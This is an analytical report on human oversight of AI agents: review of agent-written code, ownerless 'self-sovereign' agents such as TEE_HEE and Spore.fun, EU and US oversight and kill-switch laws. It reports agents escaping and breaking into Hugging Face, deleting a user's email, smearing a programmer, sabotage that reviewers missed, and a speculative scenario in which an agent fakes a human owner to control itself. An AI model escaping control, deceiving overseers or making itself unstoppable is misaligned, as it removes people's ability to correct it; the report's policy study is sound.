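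Most organisations still delegate only short stretches of work to agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, of which 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened. The AI companies delegate more. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August 2026, researchers at OpenAI were running 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday. That figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' work anyone checked.

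### Control with better tools, or work nobody understands?

The optimistic reading is that Sumner was in control throughout, because he decided what counted as success, could stop the agents, changed their instructions when they went wrong, and put his name to the result. Nobody expects the head of a large software project to have read every line. Careful human review of a million lines isn't a realistic alternative, and a test that runs the same way on every change is more dependable than a tired reader.

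The pessimistic reading is that passing the tests doesn't show that the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused a visible failure, and sometimes made a silent mistake that got past the checks. People readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent mistakes and remained highly confident, either because they ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or because they saw evidence of it and misread it. In earlier interviews, one person reported paying little attention to what the agent was doing unless it wasn't working.

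Experienced developers have the same habit. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would do what its plan said. Both assumptions are usually reasonable. But the empty stand-ins from Sumner's agents would have passed the first check, which was only whether the code compiled.

In another study that Long and colleagues describe, 94% of more than 100 developers missed deliberate sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them about it. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code. These results don't justify going back to reading everything, because a rule requiring review would help only if developers had time for it, and they would again need the 120 hours mentioned earlier.

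The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the controller would do better to spend her time on checks that make mistakes visible, because people respond well to a failure they can see. She should look hardest at what those checks don't cover. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start overseeing the agent while configuring it and planning the work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which also suggests that planning is where they pay attention.

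The optimistic reading fits the Bun port better, mainly because it was a port. The old program was a complete specification, and the tests existed before the agents started. Sumner says that anyone who understood the old version would understand the new one, because the agents translated the code closely. None of this applies when an agent designs a new program and writes its own tests. If the agent misunderstands the request, the program and the tests can both reflect that mistake, so the tests pass anyway.

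### Which tasks suit which kind of control

How often the agent succeeds matters too. Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of routine repairs without help, 50% of new features, and 25% of changes to the design of a whole system.

Suppose also that a checker accepts all the good results and catches either 90% or 50% of the bad ones. The last two columns show how much of the accepted work would still be wrong.

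| Kind of work | Completed unaided | Wrong, if she catches 90% of failures | Wrong, if she catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repairs | 80% | 2% | 11% |
| New features | 50% | 9% | 33% |
| Changes to the design of a whole system | 25% | 23% | 60% |

The success rates are made up, and the calculation assumes that every failure looks like a finished job. Many agents probably report when they are stuck, which would lower the figures in the last two columns. But the same quality of checking can be adequate for one kind of work and far too weak for another, even with the same agent.

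The agent's success rate doesn't determine how much checking a task needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. The second system was probably better at indicating which answers needed review. On the shop's 3,000 refunds, that difference would be 288 reviews, or nearly ten hours of the manager's time.

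| Task | How someone can check it | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Porting a program that has a large set of tests | Existing tests, before release | Check the result and read samples |
| Writing a new feature, with tests by the same agent | Tests that may share the agent's mistake | Approve the plan, write some tests independently, read the sensitive parts |
| Deleting records from a live database | Often only after the damage | Approve the action |
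| Drafting legal advice | An expert has to read it | Expert reads it before anyone relies on it |

Anthropic argues against requiring human approval for every action, because this slows the work down without necessarily making it safer. The data support this for most coding. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, so a programmer could approve only those and skip more than 99% of the prompts. But Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and the checking can use up the time an agent saves.

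Refunds are somewhere in between, because a payment is hard to take back but the shop can check the decisions before any money moves. It could build a version of Bun's tests from 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, including polite letters about undelivered sofas and angry letters about delivered ones. The contractor would have to run the agent on all 200 before it started on the backlog, and again whenever anyone changed the model or its instructions. At five minutes a claim, the manager would need about 17 hours to assemble the set, compared with 100 hours to approve every refund. She would also have to keep the claims away from the agent until the test, or it could learn the answers.

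## Agents built to run without an owner

Jarred Sumner could stop his coding agents at any time, and everyone knew they were his, but some developers deliberately build agents that have no known owner and that they cannot stop. They want nobody, including themselves, to be able to take over the agent's accounts or switch it off, because they think this protects the people who deal with it.

### Locking the developers out

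Somebody usually knows an agent's passwords, so the public has to trust that this person isn't secretly acting in its place. In 2024 the AI company Nous Research and developers from the blockchain group Flashbots tried to remove the need for that trust. They built TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on X, and ran it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor where the computer's owner can't read a program's secrets or change the program while it runs.

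TEE_HEE took over its accounts in four steps:

1. The developers gave the sealed program the password to an email account that had no recovery options.
2. The program replaced that password with one it had generated itself.
3. It logged in to X, set another new password, linked the account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that would let a person back in.
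4. The chip signed a certificate containing the account's name and a digital fingerprint of the program. Anyone could calculate the fingerprint of the published code and check that the two matched.

The program also generated the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the program then posted on X every 30 minutes, and no developer could act as the agent during the run.

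The certificate shows only which program controlled the account. The words came from a language model outside the sealed hardware, which the developers reached through a company called OpenRouter. They admit that they trusted OpenRouter to pass on the model's answers faithfully. They also kept two safeguards. They could stop TEE_HEE at any time by unplugging its only machine, and the program released the passwords to them after seven days, though they couldn't correct it before then.

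### Agents that live on meme coins

Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Its agents ran in sealed hardware on a network of computers that anyone can rent with cryptocurrency. An agent on such a network can in principle rent another host if one disconnects it. The agents kept their money on a blockchain, where whoever holds the key controls the funds and no bank can close the account.

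Each agent raised money by issuing a meme coin, a token whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets. If the total value of its coins reached $500,000, the agent created offspring with slightly altered settings. If it did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, it had to shut itself down.

For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its developers. The agents issued coins, paid for computing, posted on X and reproduced as designed. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, and the original had $114,072 in its wallet.

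Outsiders caused much of the trouble. Traders and bots watched the agents' wallets and bought each new coin as soon as it appeared, which ruined the early launches. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice. The agents also stored every reply they received, and trolls found that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending the insult many times. Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, gave opposite answers when a developer proposed letting people help design their offspring. Hu and Rong attribute this to chance and to the different conversations in the agents' memories.

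Someone could probably have switched these agents off. Hu and Rong (2026) say in *Sovereign Agents* that even the developers couldn't terminate one, but they reported in an earlier study that the developers had a kill switch that could terminate any agent at will. The agents also depended on X, which can suspend accounts and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools.

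### What full independence would require

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can keep itself running without human involvement. Their definition includes four properties, and neither experiment had all four.

| Property | What it means | TEE_HEE | Spore.fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | It works without a human supervising it | Yes, for a week | Mostly, but the developers had to repair the launches |
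| Resource autonomy | It earns and spends enough to keep itself running | It had a wallet, but its job was only to post | Yes, while traders bought its coin |
| Persistence | It can move or copy itself, so no single party can easily shut it down | No, it ran on one machine | Partly, because it still depended on X and its developers |
| Adaptive capability | It changes its methods when conditions change | No, the hardware prevented changes to its code | A little, through its memory |

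Whether such an agent survives depends largely on whether its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and whether it starts new copies faster than people shut them down. If hosts delete five copies a day and the agent starts six, the number of copies grows by one a day, even though no single copy lasts long.

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues still saw several barriers. Small mistakes build up over long jobs, and agents that rewrite their own instructions often break something that used to work. No good benchmark measured an agent's earnings and spending together. They also cited a test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of what the much stronger agents of late 2026 could earn.

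### Does any agent pay its own way?

An agent called Sami writes a blog about trying to support itself. In one post, it reported spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days (samiopenlife, 2026). At that rate of spending, it would have to earn about 47 times as much to break even.

Sami has nevertheless become an example of success. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relies on a single X thread, which it warns readers to treat carefully. It says a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them unattended, and that five ran out of money while Sami survived by looking for paid coding jobs and selling books. If the $600 figure is right, Sami had at most $650 of its own for those 79 days, so somebody must have supplied the other $1,720.

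Other attempts look no better. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents from a platform where each one gets a deposit and has to earn money before the deposit runs out. In many of the entries, the agent built something and nobody paid for it. One agent ran 950 times without finding a customer, and another served five requests, all free. A list of failures can't show how many agents on the platform make a profit, and users shut some of these down early.

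In February 2026, Sigil Wen described the software Automaton with the words "No human operator required" and wrote that an agent that can't pay stops existing. TBPN Digest (2026) explains that an agent with a wallet can rent computers and pay for its own model without a human approving each purchase. But in the same description, Wen mentions having bought more servers for the project's cloud service, and an agent that rents one of them still depends on a machine that a known person bought.

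The original Spore.fun agent came closest to supporting itself, but its money came from people speculating on its coin, and that income can vanish as soon as traders lose interest. None of these agents has covered its costs by selling useful work. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs only one profitable niche, and that cheaper computing will create more of them. They will probably be right eventually, so the lack of a successful agent in 2026 is only weak evidence that there will be none in 2028.

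### Why anyone would want this

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed eight people who had built or deployed such agents and analysed eight recorded talks from an industry summit. The interviewees mainly distrusted other people. In cryptocurrency, founders have often persuaded the public to buy a token, then sold their own holdings and disappeared. One developer said that if only the agent has the keys, "it won't be dumped". Another asked how else people who deposit money with an agent could know that nobody will hijack it. The builders also wanted agents that no company or government could censor.

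One objection is that sealed hardware protects an agent's bad decisions as well as its good ones. The language model inside makes the same mistakes as any other. In Spore.fun, people mentioned a certain token so often that an agent came to treat it as its own. On another interviewee's app, agents publish posts that break the community's norms, and nobody can delete the posts. The operator of an ordinary agent would correct it or turn it off. Adding a kill switch to a sealed agent would give some human the power that the builders wanted to remove, which Hu and colleagues call a fundamental dilemma.

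The dilemma is less severe for builders who only want to prevent theft. Suppose an agent manages $1 million for 500 investors. Its builders could let any three of five trustees pause it, for example if it started buying worthless tokens, without giving any trustee a way to withdraw the money. The investors could still take out their own shares. One of the interviewees already offers a similar system, in which several key holders must agree before anyone changes the agent.

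Censorship is a harder problem, because a government can force trustees to stop an agent. If an agent republishes banned news reports, its builders have good reason to want no stop button. They could choose trustees in five different countries, which would make coercion difficult but would also slow down a stop that everyone agreed was necessary. Few agents need this much protection. Interviewees and speakers suggested uses such as managing funds, moderating online groups and playing characters in games, and most of these would work well with a pause button.

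The builders also had more responsibility than their designs suggest. One said that someone else had launched a coin connected with the agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible".

### When the owner dies or loses the key

An agent can also lose its controller without anyone intending it. The owner may die or lose the key needed to give it orders. If the owner is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain, the members may stop taking part. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that nothing on the blockchain marks the change. The agent keeps trading, but nobody is checking it. If it runs out of money it freezes, and anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later.

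Their paper is speculative design. They explore a problem by inventing a document from the future, a technical standard called ERC-42424 dated 20 February 2035. The standard requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a collectively governed fund.

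Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to defeat their own standard, with language models helping to play both attackers and defenders. The system needs proof that an owner has died, so the attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead and take her agents. They can also hide a death to keep control of the dead person's agents. Worst of all, if a valuable agent passes automatically to an heir, the heir has a reason to have the owner killed. In response, the defenders require several independent witnesses and a delay in which a supposedly dead owner can object.

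In the final attack, the agent fakes a human owner for itself. It buys identity credentials on the black market and hires people to pass the face or fingerprint checks. It then names a wallet that it secretly controls as the heir. The records now list a verified human owner and an heir, but nobody can meet this owner. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, which leaves the agent in control of itself.

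No agent has done this, and the story isn't evidence of how likely it is. But each step has a real counterpart. People already hire others to pass identity checks, and the operators of China's agent registry expect a black market in verified owners. The story also shows a weakness in any rule that requires only a name on a form. A fake owner is a more extreme version of the manager whose name is on 3,000 refunds she has never looked at.

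A simpler safeguard would be to pause the agent unless its owner renews its authority every 90 days. This needs no proof of death, and it would also work when an owner had merely lost interest. The agent would have to have no access to the renewal key, or it could renew its own authority indefinitely. Like the fictional standard, the safeguard would cover only agents whose builders chose to include it.

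### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard suggest treating AI agents much as medieval English law treated animals, which also act on their own and sometimes have no owner. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that people then regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and killed wolves. The Harvard scholars classify an AI system by how dangerous it is and whether anyone is accountable for it. The examples below come from Farrar and from an interview with Weinstock, Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

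| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that offers a discount by mistake | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: an agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner |

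Weinstock also describes stray dogs, agents that finished their task long ago and are still running because nobody turned them off.

The framework is easy to remember, but its real examples of ownerless agents are questionable. Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. This description matches MJ Rathbun, which had an operator who was hiding. Farrar compares the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to wolves, but those agents belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers. If courts are too quick to decide that an agent is wild, owners will have a strong incentive to give up control of their agents.

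Hu and Fangting note that animal law punishes people who abandon domestic animals, because otherwise owners could escape responsibility by releasing them. A similar rule for AI would make anyone who deliberately released an agent responsible for what it did later, even if they could no longer control it, because they chose to give up that control. The rule wouldn't help when an owner has died or nobody can identify who released the agent, but it would cover everyone who released such an agent under their own name.

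Weinstock also raises the possibility of giving agents a legal status like a company's, so that victims could sue them. Qu and colleagues think this could be useful if courts can seize the agent's money, but they warn that people could use that status to avoid liability. They would therefore keep the agent's backers liable as well. Their caution is sensible, because a victim who sued Sami could collect very little.

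### Pressure on hosts and payment firms

Every agent needs a computer, and most need services from companies that could refuse them. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that no one ends up responsible because each company in the chain has a good excuse. The cable operator doesn't know what its cables carry, and the host can't see inside the sealed hardware the agent runs on. But the host can still ask who is renting the machine.

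Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without proof of who owns it. A shop might let such an agent browse but not buy. Hu and Fangting add that the companies that issue stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens. One of the builders in *Trustless Autonomy* conceded that most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to outside services.

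Earning enough money to keep running is already the hardest part for these agents, so even modest obstacles could keep their numbers down. Qu and colleagues expect controls to make them rarer but not eliminate them, because agents can move to hosts in other countries. The obstacles would also hinder human users with good reasons for privacy.

### If ownerless agents are inevitable

Dean Ball thinks agents without owners are certain to arrive, although he opposes the industry's quiet acceptance that AI will sideline humans. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he writes that the first ones may escape from an AI company during training or testing, or that people may release them on purpose. He has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release such agents.

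Ball thinks a complete ban on ownerless agents would mostly be a mistake. An agent that can't work legally can still pay for its computing through crime, so a ban might reduce the number of ownerless agents but make more of them criminal. He would instead give every agent a permanent identifier. Most identifiers would lead to a human, and agents without an owner could still do lawful business. If one committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. He would also restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, so that they couldn't, for example, buy a street of houses and bulldoze it.

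The prediction may well be correct, but Ball says such agents could remain few or spread enormously, depending partly on how profitable independence is. Letting them work legally makes independence more profitable. A blacklisted agent could also try to return as a copy with a new identifier. Ball considers blacklisting every ownerless agent that runs on the same model, which would prevent this but would punish many agents for what one did.

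His proposal is easier to reconcile with the requirement for a responsible controller if that requirement applies to tasks as well as agents. If the furniture shop hires an ownerless agent to process its refunds, the shop is still the principal and is still accountable to its customers, and its manager can still cancel the payment key. The refund task therefore has a responsible controller even though the agent has no owner. But there is no responsible controller when the agent finishes the job and spends its fee on something for itself.

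## Laws that require an overseer or a shutdown switch

The furniture shop's manager can cancel the payment key only because the shop gave her that power. Lawmakers have started to make such arrangements compulsory. One approach requires organisations to appoint a human overseer for an AI system. The other requires AI companies to build a way to shut the system down, and lets a government order them to use it.

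### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed rules requiring an overseer. They cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agent that pays furniture refunds probably isn't one of them. But if the shop used the same agent to reject job applicants, it would become high-risk. The shop could then take on the duties of the system's provider, normally the company that develops it, because the Act treats anyone who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use as its provider.

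Article 14 tells providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
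- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

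The requirement that overseers have "authority" may be the most useful part of Article 26, since on paper it rules out a nominal overseer who takes the blame but can't change anything. But the article doesn't specify how much authority they need, so an employer could let an overseer reverse a single rejection without letting them change the rule that produced it.

Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments the EU adopted that year, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, so no employer has yet had to show that its overseer can do what the articles require. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

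### A thousand actions an hour

Suppose a large employer has an agent that handles 250 job applications an hour. For each one, the agent opens the file, compares it with the requirements, records a score and sends a reply. That is 1,000 actions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. It rejects 200 of the 250 applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Can good design provide it at this speed? |
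|---|---|
| Understand the agent's limits | Mostly. The provider can test the agent and document its known weaknesses beforehand |
| Spot anomalies | Partly. Software can raise an alarm if rejections jump from 80% to 95%, but probably not if the agent wrongly rejects three good applicants an hour |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training can explain the bias but doesn't remove it |
| Interpret the output | Only for the applications she reads |
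| Override or reverse a decision | Yes, if the agent holds its replies. If it sends them at once, she can only apologise |
| Stop the agent safely | Yes, if the stop finishes or cancels the current reply |

If the overseer spent two minutes on each rejection, an hour of the agent's work would take her 6 hours and 40 minutes. The employer would need seven people reading continuously to keep up with one agent, or 34 to check all 1,000 actions at that pace.

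An overseer with a stop button doesn't have to read everything, but she does have to notice that something is wrong. If that takes her 15 minutes, the agent will already have sent 50 rejections. The employer can solve this by holding every reply until the next morning. Applicants would wait a day longer, but the agent would work just as fast.

After an eight-hour shift, the queue would contain 1,600 rejections. She could override any of them, but reading them all would take more than 53 hours. On one reading, her power to override is enough to satisfy Article 14, which lists what overseers must be *able* to do. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Article 26 requires the deployer to give them support, which arguably includes enough time. On that stricter reading, the employer would have to slow the agent down, hire more people, or have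 the overseer concentrate on the doubtful cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits a system that recommends an action to a person, who can reject the recommendation before anything happens. An agent's output is often the action itself, such as sending an email, which a person can't undo once the recipient has read it. For agents, the duty to allow an override makes sense only if there is a delay before any action that is hard to undo, and the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

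### Singapore and California

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework tells organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, and to divide responsibility among the people involved. It also recommends checkpoints where a human must approve an action, particularly a high-stakes or irreversible one, and regular audits of whether this oversight works.

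For the hiring agent, a sensible checkpoint would be just before it sends a reply. The agent could open, compare and score applications without approval, which covers 750 of its 1,000 hourly actions. This approach suits agents better than Article 14 does, but the framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it pays no fine. The remaining 250 actions an hour are also still far too many for one person to approve unless she approves them in groups.

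California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in autumn 2026, is a narrower rule for the workplace. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the law stops AI from disciplining or firing workers on its own. With any such rule, it is difficult to decide how much a human must do for a decision to count as theirs rather than the machine's. A manager who confirms a dismissal in four seconds has taken part in it but has arguably not decided it. An earlier version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have addressed this by requiring employers that relied mainly on an automated system to use a human reviewer who also gathered other relevant information.

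Another California law, AB 316, doesn't require an overseer, but since January 2026 it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the refund agent empties a customer's account, neither the shop nor the contractor can escape liability by saying the agent did it by itself.

AB 316 closes only part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The second defence reflects Matthias's central argument, though it is weak for a shop that gave its agent access to the whole payment system. The law gives companies a reason to control their agents without telling them how, which is useful when agents change faster than legislation. But it works through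 lawsuits, and few people will sue over an $80 refund.

### Does the overseer help?

The main objection to compulsory overseers is that people are bad at the job. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that research suggested people couldn't do, such as judging when an algorithm was wrong. Worse, the presence of a human could make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to show evidence that their form of oversight works and to submit that evidence to public review.

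Two years later, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, seemed to support him. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. The pair did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

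A competent overseer can still reduce the number of correct decisions. Suppose the hiring agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. The overseer reviews them all and corrects half of the 50 mistakes, but she also overrules 4% of the correct decisions. She fixes 25 and spoils 38, so the number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 937.

Now suppose the agent can pick out its 100 most doubtful decisions, 30 of which are wrong, and she reviews only those. With the same skill, she fixes 15 errors and spoils about three correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions rises to 962, and she spends 90% less time reviewing. The same overseer can therefore improve or worsen the results depending on which decisions she reviews.

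Those experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and typically gave a person a recommendation from a system much weaker than today's agents. But newer evidence is also discouraging. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. Their task was close to the job that Article 14 gives an overseer, and they were people who might hold that job.

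In Anthropic's 2026 study of coding agents, by contrast, testers and a classifier together would have stopped slightly more dangerous commands than the classifier alone. The testers could add blocks but not remove them, so they couldn't undo the classifier's correct ones. They could still block harmless commands, which the comparison didn't count, but a needless block usually wastes only a few minutes. Giving an overseer a veto is therefore safer than letting her replace any decision with her own, at least where doing nothing is harmless. A veto doesn't help much in hiring, because rejecting a good applicant does harm.

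Defenders of oversight can also reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A rejected applicant may want a person who will listen and can reverse the decision, even if that person makes more mistakes. And someone who presses the stop button once in five years may prevent a disaster without visibly changing the average. Both replies are good, but they justify an appeals desk and an emergency stop, not a person who looks at every case. Green's demand for evidence also still stands, since Article 14 doesn't require providers to test whether overseers catch mistakes. The EU could still ask for such tests before December 2027.

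### The AI Kill Switch Act

The second legal strategy focuses more on whether anyone can turn the system off than on whether anyone is watching it. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. They did so days after the disclosure of the OpenAI agent's escape and break-in at Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

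The bill would make large AI companies maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to do any of these things after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
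- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The damage threshold is so high that the furniture shop's worst case, 3,000 wrong refunds, would come to only 0.24% of it. But the last kind of incident has no minimum harm, and its wording is broad. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email arguably pursued a goal she hadn't intended, so if it ran on a covered model, a Secretary could call that a loss of control. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. A lost inbox would justify suspending one account, but not switching off a model that millions of people use.

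None of this applies to red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, or to "other structured testing". The exception is reasonable, because a company that provokes bad behaviour in a laboratory shouldn't trigger an emergency. But the bill doesn't specify when a test ends. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which suggests that the exception no longer covers an agent that escapes. It doesn't define structured testing, so a company could argue that a test is still under way even after the agent has reached someone else's servers. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exception as soon as the system acts outside the test environment.

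A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the government then checks. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company the bill covers, with $500 million in AI revenue the previous year, would owe the equivalent of that revenue after 25 days. A company with $20 billion in AI revenue would take 1,000 days to reach the same point. The Secretary can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene, and this is probably the stronger threat for the largest companies.

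In August 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu called on Congress to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill before the end of the year (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, on his website). The bill was still one of several proposals in mid-November, and any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### California's version

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that included a kill switch. The state's next law on advanced models, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure, and a State Assembly committee called it a "light-touch approach" in its analysis. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

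Under recommendations released on 18 November, California would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down.

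| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
| Who would have to obey | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | AI developers |
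| Trigger | One of the four kinds of incident, outside testing | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours for most serious incidents, 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
| Status in late November 2026 | A bill | Advice to the legislature |

California's trigger is narrower in that the company gets the first chance to act. This seems right for most incidents, since the company knows its system better than any official. The shorter reporting deadline also makes the power more practical. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour takes 360,000 in 15 days, so a Secretary who hears about the problem only then is too late to stop most of them.

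These are still recommendations, and legislators can't propose new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". He will have to get the idea through the legislature, because Newsom's term ends in January.

### Who pulls it, what goes off, and when

Supporters and critics agree that a dangerous system should have an off switch, but disagree about who should control it. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that lawmakers had left it "dangerously unclear" who uses the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified.

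Supporters of the federal bill can point out that it addresses each of these questions, and that the government has already stopped an AI model with none of them settled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The government said it acted because a partner had shown how to get past a model's safeguards and build a cyber weapon, while Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and already known. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, described the result as a demonstrated kill switch with no doctrine for its use.

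The bill is an improvement on that. It names the official, lists the triggers, and requires a report to Congress. Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. But the process heavily favours the government. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force while it waits. The Secretary has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. Most companies would go to court only after that, although the bill lets them do so sooner. A week's delay in lifting a mistaken order is acceptable when the concern is an agent attacking a power grid, but in a political dispute over what a chatbot said, it could seriously damage a company. A wide definition of lost control makes an order in such a dispute easier to justify.

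Deciding what to shut off is partly a technical question. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that someone can intervene at many levels, from a single chip or network address to a whole data centre. Each level's owner controls the switch, and that owner may not be the company that made the model. An official therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. California's plan also describes several layers of intervention instead of one switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

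Under the federal bill, the order goes to a company that operates the system and offers it to others. This works well when the company runs the model on its own servers. Cutting off the model would also stop sub-agents that no one had listed, if they used the same model. But an agent like MJ Rathbun, which switched between several companies' models, could carry on with another provider's. The bill lets the Secretary consider how a company releases its models when deciding which ones to cover, but a company couldn't stop a copy of an open model on somebody's laptop even if the law required it to.

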